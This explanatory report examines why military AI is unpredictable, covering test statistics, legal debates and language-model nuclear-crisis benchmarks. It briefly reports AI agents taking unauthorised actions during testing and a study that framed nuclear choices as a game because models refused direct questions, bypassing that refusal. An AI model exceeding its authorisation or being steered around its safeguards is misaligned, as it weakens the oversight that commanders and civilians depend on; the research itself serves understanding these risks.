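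Some software keeps learning after deployment, so test results describe only how it behaved when tested. The Department of Defense considers such systems not yet widespread, but gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its operators might barely notice the change until a mission required it to cross brown ground. New learning can also overwrite old learning, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. After months of routine patrols, a system may no longer respond properly to rare but important events such as an ambush.

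Developers can prevent a system from learning in the field by freezing the model before deployment. But an enemy can study a frozen model and learn how it responds, so a system that adapts may have an advantage. Armed forces want weapons whose behaviour their own commanders can predict but the enemy can't, and learning in the field makes it hard to have both.

Random variation also makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. A large language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Two officers who ask the same planning assistant to rank the same three courses of action may therefore get different rankings. Researchers have measured such inconsistency in simulated military crises. Developers can switch off the random choice, but a small change in the wording of the question may still change the answer.

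The output of image software can vary from moment to moment even if the program contains no randomness. If the alert threshold is 0.50 and a slight change in light moves a vehicle's score from 0.51 in one video frame to 0.49 in the next, the alert will flicker on and off. Engineers in some fields would not accept this. According to *New Paper*, a post about research on the reliability of AI agents, a nuclear reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown, so good average performance is not enough.

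Systems that work well alone can also behave unexpectedly together. Twenty drones in a swarm form 190 pairs, and the drones in each pair may influence each other in ways that no test of a single drone would reveal. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that hidden interactions can create feedback loops, and that these may be more likely when systems use machine learning. Backup components don't always help, because they can make the whole system more complex.

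Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side had a similar system, each system's fire could trigger more from the other, and the exchange could escalate before officers on either side knew how it had begun.

Identical machines can also all fail at once. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, points out that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly across a whole force. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each fails on one day in 1,000 on average. If the failures are independent, about one drone will fail each day. If the drones instead share a flaw that a rare weather pattern exposes on one day in 1,000, all 1,000 will fail on that day, although the average failure rate is the same.

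General-purpose AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, also took unauthorised actions during testing in 2026, as OpenAI acknowledged in its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### The operational design domain

Developers try to contain these surprises by stating the conditions in which they intend a system to work, called its operational design domain. For a drone that detects vehicles, the domain might be dry, open country in daylight, at heights between 500 and 2,000 metres, with working satellite navigation and a fixed list of vehicle types. Test results are a reasonable guide to performance within those limits, but nobody has the evidence to say whether the system will work well or fail at once outside them. *Principles into Practice*, a British card on military ethics, treats performance within the domain as one measure of reliability,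 for which British policy has its own requirements.

War tends to push systems outside the domain they were designed for. An enemy who learns that a drone needs satellite navigation will jam the signal. Shelling turns streets into rubble, and displaced people fill areas that planners expected to be empty. The army using the system may also move to a new region or face new equipment.

Soldiers also find new uses for the equipment they have. American engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, to destroy fixed targets such as buildings, and operators later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects similar adaptation with autonomous systems. In its example, a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation is built for a minor conflict, but commanders then need it in a major war where the enemy blocks the signal. GBU-12 operators could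 adjust their technique as they learned what the bomb could do. An autonomous system has no operator in continuous control, so testers have to establish beforehand whether it can perform the new task.

A stated limit protects people only if someone notices when the system has crossed it. A commander can check a drone's height or the time of day, but will find it much harder to check whether local clothing or building styles differ from those in the training data. The software may also give no sign that anything is wrong. When the US Air Force's experimental target recogniser was mostly wrong, its confidence stayed high. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that testers should assess whether a system will reliably warn its operator when it isn't working as designed.

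Engineers can also add a separate monitor that blocks unsafe actions during a mission, a method called runtime assurance. A monitor can stop a drone from leaving a fixed area because navigation instruments measure position directly. It is less useful for enforcing a rule such as "do not attack near civilians" if it depends on the same camera software that failed to detect the civilians.

A narrower domain makes a system more predictable but less useful, so commanders under pressure have a reason to use it outside that domain, especially if it has worked well so far.

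### What a clean test record proves

Testing can put a limit on how often a system is likely to fail, but showing that a serious failure is rare takes a great many trials. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and the result of each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

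(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take just over four years at 20 live trials a day. If the system failed once, the bound would rise to about 4.7 ÷ n, and testers would need roughly 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

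Even 1 failure in 10,000 may be too many. Software that classifies 10,000 vehicles a day would make about one such error every day.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the system will operate. Suppose a detector passes 30,000 trials in dry weather without a failure. It is then deployed where 10 per cent of missions take place in snow, and it fails in 20 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is at least 2 per cent, which is 200 times the bound from the tests, because that bound was calculated correctly but applied only to dry weather.

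It is also easy to run trials that are not independent. If testers run 100 filmed scenes 300 times each, but the software gives the same answer every time it processes a scene, the 30,000 results amount to only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent. Testers may have to start the count again if the software is retrained. An enemy who searches for weaknesses does not choose situations at random, so a failure rate based on random trials may be far too low.

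Testers cannot eliminate unpredictability by trying every combination of conditions, because there are too many. If ten factors, such as light, rain, ground colour and the number of people nearby, each have ten possible settings, there are already 10 billion combinations. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. IDA likewise concludes in a separate 2019 paper that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which such a system might have to make a decision.

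Simulation helps because computers can run trillions of scenarios, but they can do so only by simplifying the world, which makes each result less accurate. Realistic field exercises are more accurate, but they are slow and expensive and can cover few situations. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that testers first run large batches of simulations on single components, such as a camera and its detection software, to find where performance begins to fall. It recommends that they then focus live trials on those conditions, since testers learn little from a test that the system is certain to pass or fail. If the live results differ from the simulation, the simulation usually contains a mistaken assumption, and the testers correct it and repeat the work before adding more components.

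This method uses trials much more efficiently than repeating the same easy test, but it still depends on people thinking of the relevant conditions. For example, testers who do not suspect that red objects matter will not put a red tarpaulin in the simulation.

### Foreseeable effects and lawful attacks

One argument against unpredictable weapons is that the rules on distinction and proportionality require a commander to judge an attack's effects in advance. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot reliably estimate civilian harm or weigh it against the military advantage, and so cannot lawfully order the attack. Additional Protocol I also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The Red Cross has proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons for similar reasons.

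In some versions of the argument, users must understand a system as well as predict what it will do. According to Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, commanders cannot exercise the reasonable judgement that the law requires if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected a target. The campaign group Article 36 argues that users need to understand a weapon sufficiently because they otherwise lose the ability to predict its behaviour, and that this understanding is a crucial means of keeping meaningful human control.

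The main reply is that the law has never required certainty. A gunner knows how widely shells scatter at a given range, though not exactly where the next one will land, so the commander can estimate how many civilians are in the area where it might fall. On this view, a weapon may be lawful if its statistical performance stays within known bounds.

Suppose a loitering munition can attack only inside a square two kilometres wide, and only for 20 minutes. Its warhead has known effects, and realistic tests show that it attacks a civilian vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. The commander doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, but can estimate the likely harm and compare it with the military advantage.

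Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares Holland Michel's tunnel drone to soldiers. Nobody can know exactly what soldiers will do inside an unfamiliar tunnel network either, but commanders still send them in. Wood thinks commanders should ask whether they can predict what a system will do given particular inputs, rather than whether they can predict everything that will happen.

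The reply is partly right, but it depends on error bounds that hold where the attack takes place. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from open country, it cannot be assumed to apply in a town. Boothby raises the harder problem that a system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. An error rate also leaves out how bad each error is, so 1 in 1,000 could mean a damaged lorry or an attack on a crowded bus. The artillery comparison is weakest when conditions change, because gunners understand why shells scatter and can calculate how wind or range will alter the pattern. With a black box, there may be nobody who knows which changes in the surroundings will affect the system's behaviour.

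Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and does not conclude that every unexplained system is unlawful. He suggests that states may need to set different thresholds for different uses. A decision on whether to use a nuclear weapon, for example, might require absolute confidence. He also thinks that commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful when used within the limits the state has set. This places much of the burden on the people who test and review weapons. It also means that a commander who uses a system outside those limits can no longer rely on the review, and Boothby says that a change in the intended use calls for further legal advice.

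People also make mistakes, and a fair comparison has to count them. Boothby accepts this and adds that human error probably becomes more likely as warfare speeds up. But he thinks investigators can identify and understand a person's mistake, and others can learn from it, whereas with AI they may not discover what went wrong in time, or at all. This matters most when a system is used repeatedly, because a force that cannot find the cause of one failure has little assurance that the system will not fail again.

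Unpredictability also makes it harder to assign responsibility after an attack. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet people who deploy autonomous systems know that all of them fail sometimes. Holland Michel, quoted by UNIDIR, describes their failure modes as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". A commander can therefore foresee that harm will happen without foreseeing when or how. Commanders could be responsible for nearly every failure if the law requires only general foresight, but for very few if it requires specific foresight.

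Taddeo and colleagues propose managing the risk before deployment by adapting the safety principle that an organisation should make a risk as low as reasonably practical. Decisions with a greater impact would require lower risk and more care from designers and users. Under this approach, fairly unpredictable software could be acceptable for sorting spare parts but not for recommending targets. They would also assess people and AI together as a team, because an operator's response to a surprising result affects the harm. They acknowledge that their framework would not identify or reduce every risk on its own.

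### Do operators need explanations?

Explainable AI aims to remedy the black-box problem by designing software so that people can make sense of its results. A target detector might, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced its decision. Wood argues that explainable AI is much less useful to soldiers in battle than to engineers.

Wood begins with autonomous weapons that contain no AI, such as close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles and rely mainly on an object's speed and heading. A crew that knows when such a weapon works and when it does not can operate it responsibly without being able to design or repair it. Some opaque AI is used for tasks where it is unlikely to select the wrong target. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition connected to a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several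 areas. Nobody could fully explain all their decisions, but he considers targeting mistakes much less likely in combat between fighter jets.

When a weapon acts without live supervision, no one is there to read an explanation of its behaviour during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition under which the weapon might encounter a target, which would make it too long to use.

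Operators who supervise a system live may have only seconds to read an explanation. A short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an image program that had to identify a photograph of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the picture supported the answer "Siberian husky", and another showed which parts supported "transverse flute". The two maps looked remarkably similar, so an operator who saw only the husky map might have trusted the program too much.

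Wood also worries that clear explanations could persuade armed forces that anyone with general training can operate any system. He prefers close teamwork between particular operators and particular machines, built through training together, and compares this with soldiers who work with animals. A dog handler can learn to predict what a dog will do without knowing exactly why.

*Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) starts from the opposite position, as its title indicates. The disagreement is smaller over design and testing, because Wood accepts that explanations help engineers develop systems and find faults. An engineer who discovers that a vehicle is responding to the colour red, which test scores alone might never have revealed, can correct the software and add red objects to the tests. Explanations can therefore improve the predictions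 that operators later rely on, even if the operators never read the explanations themselves.

Wood's case for doing without explanations in battle also rests on his stated assumptions that armed forces act in good faith, that they set their systems to avoid false positives even if this means missing more targets, and that the systems do not learn during missions. A force that lowers its threshold to find more targets no longer meets those conditions. The teamwork he recommends also takes time, and an operator's experience is useful only while the system stays the same. After an overnight retraining like Maven's in Ukraine, some of what an operator had learned about the software could be out of date.

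## What have experiments with language models in military crises found?

Since 2024, several research teams have tested how language models behave in invented military crises. They describe a confrontation, ask a model to recommend or choose an action, and then ask again, either with one detail changed or with the same prompt. The model may be biased if its advice changes when only the country's name is different. If its advice changes when only the wording is different, or when nothing is, officers cannot predict what it will recommend. The researchers mostly compare models' answers with each other, because experts disagree about how to handle a crisis and there is no list of correct answers.

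### Eight models and 151 nuclear scenarios

The most thorough recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI. It put 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, and other experts reviewed them. Seventy-six of the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest are divided equally among arms control, intervention against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and adding extra sentences. It gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

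In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must choose one of five options: avoid any action that might escalate the conflict, threaten more conventional strikes, launch a conventional offensive, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or launch a nuclear first strike. The main measure is the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The table shows this share overall and for two of the nine nuclear-armed countries, along with how consistent each model was over five identical runs.

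| Model | Nuclear threat or use, all countries | When advising the US | When advising North Korea | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 8% | 14% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 13% | 39% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 6% | 20% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 10% | 33% | 72% | 13% |
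| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 13% | 55% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 10% | 30% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 6% | 25% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 12% | 33% | 37% | 27% |

Almost all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the model most likely to advise against any escalation (58 per cent of answers).

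Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it advised against joining or keeping to arms-control agreements in 54 per cent of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of its answers on that question. A buyer who tested a model only on escalation would learn little about its advice on arms control.

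### Different advice for different countries

The team tested for country effects by keeping each scenario the same and changing only the country that the model was advising. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for Russia and France, 14 per cent for Britain, 12 per cent for China, 11 per cent for India and Israel, and just under 10 per cent for the United States. To check whether chance could explain these differences, the team repeatedly shuffled the country labels among otherwise identical prompts. For every model, the shuffled data almost never showed differences as large as the real ones.

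Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because they say that would require a neutral reference point, which they don't have. They also argue that some differences may be strategically appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers advising China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

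The results clearly show bias in the neutral sense of a skew, but whether the skew is an error depends on how the model is used. Suppose analysts ask a model to play the North Korean leadership in a planning exercise. If the model threatens nuclear war more readily than the real leadership would, the analysts will prepare for the wrong opponent and may mistake an ordinary military alert for a prelude to attack. If the skew reflects real doctrine, it makes the exercise better. The size of the skew also varies between models. GLM recommended nuclear options for North Korea in 55 per cent of its answers and Claude in 14 per cent, so they cannot both be good predictors of what that state would do.

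By contrast, an earlier benchmark from the same two organisations, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), found that models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. It tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, swapping countries to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B were significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

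In the newer study, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations and Russia received more than Britain. This apparent reversal is hard to interpret because the 2025 scenarios offered actions such as attacks, blockades and declarations of war rather than a choice between conventional and nuclear force. On intervention, the newer models partly follow the old pattern. They recommended the most forceful action against another state's nuclear programme in 9 per cent of answers for the United States, 7 per cent for Britain and Russia, and 4 per cent for China. The figure for Israel was 22 per cent. Newer models still give different countries different advice, but which countries get the more aggressive advice depends on the subject, so an armed force could not correct for the skew with a single adjustment.

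### Different advice for the same question

All five answers were identical for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. An officer who asked DeepSeek once could not know that the next run might give quite different advice. Some of this variation comes from randomness in how the models choose words, which the team left switched on.

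The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the rate of disagreement among answers to the same question with the rate expected if the answers were shuffled at random among all the questions.

The calculation first sorts the answers into three tiers: no escalation, conventional force and nuclear force. Two answers in the same tier have a distance of 0, and two in different tiers have a distance of 1. Suppose a model is asked twice about the crisis in which half the arsenal is lost, and recommends threatening more conventional strikes the first time and threatening nuclear weapons the second. The distance is 1. If the second answer had been a conventional offensive, the distance would have been 0, even though one answer is a threat and the other an attack.

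Suppose the model also responds twice to each of three other crises. In two of them it recommends no escalation both times, and in the third it recommends conventional force both times. The two answers differ in one of the four pairs, so the observed disagreement is 0.25.

The next step is to work out the disagreement expected by chance. The eight answers consist of four for no escalation, three for conventional force and one for nuclear force. Eight answers can form 28 different pairs, and 19 of those pairs combine different tiers (4 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 1). The expected disagreement is therefore 19 ÷ 28, or about 0.68. Then:

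alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement) = 1 − (0.25 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 0.63

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the real escalation prompts, the scores ran from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini.

Alpha can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. DeepSeek advised against building nuclear weapons almost every time, and its five runs agreed on nearly every prompt, but its alpha on that subject was about 0 because there was hardly any variation to compare with chance. The tiers also don't distinguish threatening a conventional attack from launching one. The share of identical answers is a cruder measure but avoids both problems.

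A consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Different advice for a different wording

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding two sentences to the escalation scenarios. One said that the situation might threaten the country's survival, and the other said that some people were advocating a strategic nuclear strike. The additions raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Sentences like these could easily appear in a real briefing, and an officer who wanted a particular answer could add them deliberately.

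Even the order of the options had an effect. Llama chose whichever of two arms-control options was listed second 65 per cent of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order, the figure should have been close to 50. They do not consider such effects a major concern. That is reasonable for their averages, because shuffling cancels the effect out, but the effect remains for a user who asks only once, with the options in a single order.

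Changing the prompt's language has produced the largest wording effect so far. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with a rival, Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how well Alpha was doing, wrote the prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination 30 times.

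When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning (13 per cent, against 53 per cent in English), but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, launched in most runs whatever the language.

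A poor translation might have explained the result, especially as another AI model had translated the prompts. Touchent therefore kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese. In the scenario where Alpha was winning, the launch rate was 37 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when the model was told to reason in English. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40 per cent, the figure for the English prompt without any instruction about reasoning.

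When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and lost lives that were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that the training data may contain such associations because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons was shaped by the experience of survivors. This remains a guess because the companies do not publish that data. In a military alliance, two headquarters could describe the same crisis accurately in their own languages and receive opposite advice.

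### Crises that last many turns

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models behave when an opponent responds, which a single question cannot show. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one, and notified only that player.

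At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The summary from King's College London, where Payne works, understates this result by referring to threats of nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, not even a minimal one. When one side took nuclear action, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

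All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 also showed that a model's past behaviour can be a poor guide to its next move. In games without a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost to every rival. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. Its opponents had the same trouble predicting it as a human user would. In two games, Gemini referred to GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave the model a strong preference for restraint that certain defeat could overcome, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. He also concedes that each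 deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

### The 2024 studies, and which results have lasted

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how five models each controlled eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to Axios, the models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama-2 Chat.

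Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a 2024 wargame that simulated a crisis between the United States and China and offered no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let five models write their own recommendations instead of choosing from a list, then scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five models' answers varied much more than differences in phrasing could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident rather than the crisis as a whole,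 perhaps because there were fewer reasonable things to recommend.

Inconsistency has held up best as a finding, appearing in free-form answers from 2024 models and in multiple-choice answers from 2026 models. Models have also remained sensitive to the details of the scenario, as the deadline and language results show.

The evidence on escalation is more mixed. The newer models Payne tested escalated readily against each other, but when GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the nuclear benchmark, every model advised against any escalation in at least 32 per cent of its answers. The 2025 benchmark also cites a wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 repeats the comparison with human experts, so the claim that models are more aggressive than people still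 depends on tests of older systems.

### How far the results apply to real decisions

The rules of an experiment can matter more than the model. In three of these tests, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. Jensen and colleagues found that it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 escalation answers. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's tournament, and it launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs in every scenario and language. These percentages measure different things, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected to win, and deliberately made launching the best move. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side took the more forceful action. Neither result is an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear attack in a real headquarters.

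Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The game produced answers, but it may also have removed a safeguard that a real user would encounter.

Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and accepts that 21 games are too few for robust statistics. He also responds to the objection that the models were merely imitating Cold War history. He argues that models learn from human writing, so a recognisable setting lets them use what they learned in training. Each model also played both sides, and the three behaved very differently in identical conditions. If the Cold War setting had determined their behaviour, he would have expected them to manage escalation carefully and stop short of nuclear use, as the real superpowers did. This is a good answer to the objection, and it shows that the choice of model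 matters, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the scoring rules pushed all three towards escalation.

Multiple-choice questions are artificial in another way, since real advisers can attach conditions, consult allies or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues defend the format on the grounds that it lets them change one thing at a time and that military planners do present leaders with a short list of options. They also repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, all 14 of which proposed conditional cooperation. The high rates at which models refused to cooperate on arms control may therefore be partly a result of offering only yes or no, while the escalation results look more robust.

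Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say whether the models are more erratic than people. A general given the same hypothetical crisis on five different days might also give different answers. Jensen and colleagues leave the human comparison to future research, explaining that experts can disagree starkly, so a fair baseline would need answers from a wide range of people. The missing baseline weakens claims that models are unusually aggressive, but it matters less for findings that they are inconsistent, because a headquarters that buys software needs to know how much the software's advice will vary, even if human advisers vary as much.

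A model's recommendation also does harm only if someone acts on it, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments recorded the models' choices without testing how people respond to their advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a commander would normally have other advisers and sources. Armed forces would also be unlikely to use a model in the bare form researchers test. Jensen and colleagues point out that the instructions, documents and software tools an organisation adds may change a model's behaviour, so each configured system needs its own test.

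## Does human oversight correct the machine's errors?

Armed forces usually respond to worries about biased or unpredictable software by promising that a person will check its results. This works some of the time. In experiments that simulate military decisions, people deferred to machine output that was wrong or no better than a guess in about 8 to 67 per cent of cases. The studies measured different things, and their participants differed in training and in how much they could verify for themselves.

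### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Under the tightest form of oversight, a person must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. Under supervision with a veto, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. People can also set limits before a mission, such as limits on the type of target, the area and the duration, and then leave the weapon to act within them.

The same weapon can work under more than one of these arrangements. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without waiting for the operator. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents the shot in manual mode but allows it in auto-fire mode. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*,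 use the Patriot to argue that it is often impossible to tell from the hardware alone whether a system is an autonomous weapon or a decision aid. That also depends on its settings, the rules of engagement and the chain of command.

British policy accepts limits set in advance as sufficient control in some cases. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that constant live supervision could be an unnecessary constraint, and gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences may have to detect them and open fire faster than a person could react. A missile at that speed covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a crew that detects it 25 kilometres away has about 15 seconds. Someone might have time to press a button, but could hardly check whether the radar was mistaken.

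This argument is good when applied to defending a ship at sea, where the threat is fast and there may be few civilians nearby. It is much weaker for an attack on a building in a town, where the attacker can often choose when to strike. Limits set in advance also depend on the situation staying roughly as the commander assessed it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if an autonomous weapon operates for a long time or in surroundings that change quickly, the legal assessment behind an attack may be out of date by the time the weapon acts.

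Critics of autonomous weapons more often call for "meaningful human control". The advocacy group Article 36 has proposed prohibitions and duties to secure such control, and also wants rules to stop AI-driven systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The word "meaningful" implies a minimum level of control, below which a person's role is only a formality, but states have not agreed on that minimum. Blanchard and Bruun describe a widely held view that people must at least be able to foresee and control a weapon's behaviour and effects to a reasonable degree.

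The British term, context-appropriate human involvement, puts more emphasis on how weapons and situations differ. The Ministry of Defence combines the two ideas when it rejects systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Its 2022 policy doesn't say how much time, information or authority a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful. This allows oversight to differ sensibly between a ship's defences and a bombing campaign, but makes it hard for outsiders to show that a particular check is too weak.

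### How a false output becomes harm

Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision-support systems must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs, because these outputs do harm only if someone acts on them.

Suppose a system makes 100 false identifications. If reviewers accept 18 of them, there are 18 possible wrongful attacks, and if they accept 60, there are 60. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a test of the software alone would not reveal the difference.

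More accurate software can also make reviewers less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors. A better program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, but its reviewers have come to trust it and miss three-fifths of the errors. The better program still lets fewer errors through (1.2 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent), but its reviewers catch less than half of the errors it makes.

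Speed also weakens human oversight. Blanchard and Bruun point out that faster recommendations allow more attacks in a short period, possibly before anyone discovers that civilians are present. At worst, the operator passively approves whatever the software recommends. Critics have said this happened with Israel's Lavender system, but others dispute it. Connecting the software directly to a weapon adds to the risk because it removes a step at which someone might have stopped the attack.

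Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians better against being misidentified as targets than against the software undercounting how many are nearby. The software raises no alert about people it fails to detect, so the reviewer can catch an undercount only with another way to look.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement, sometimes even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

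In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

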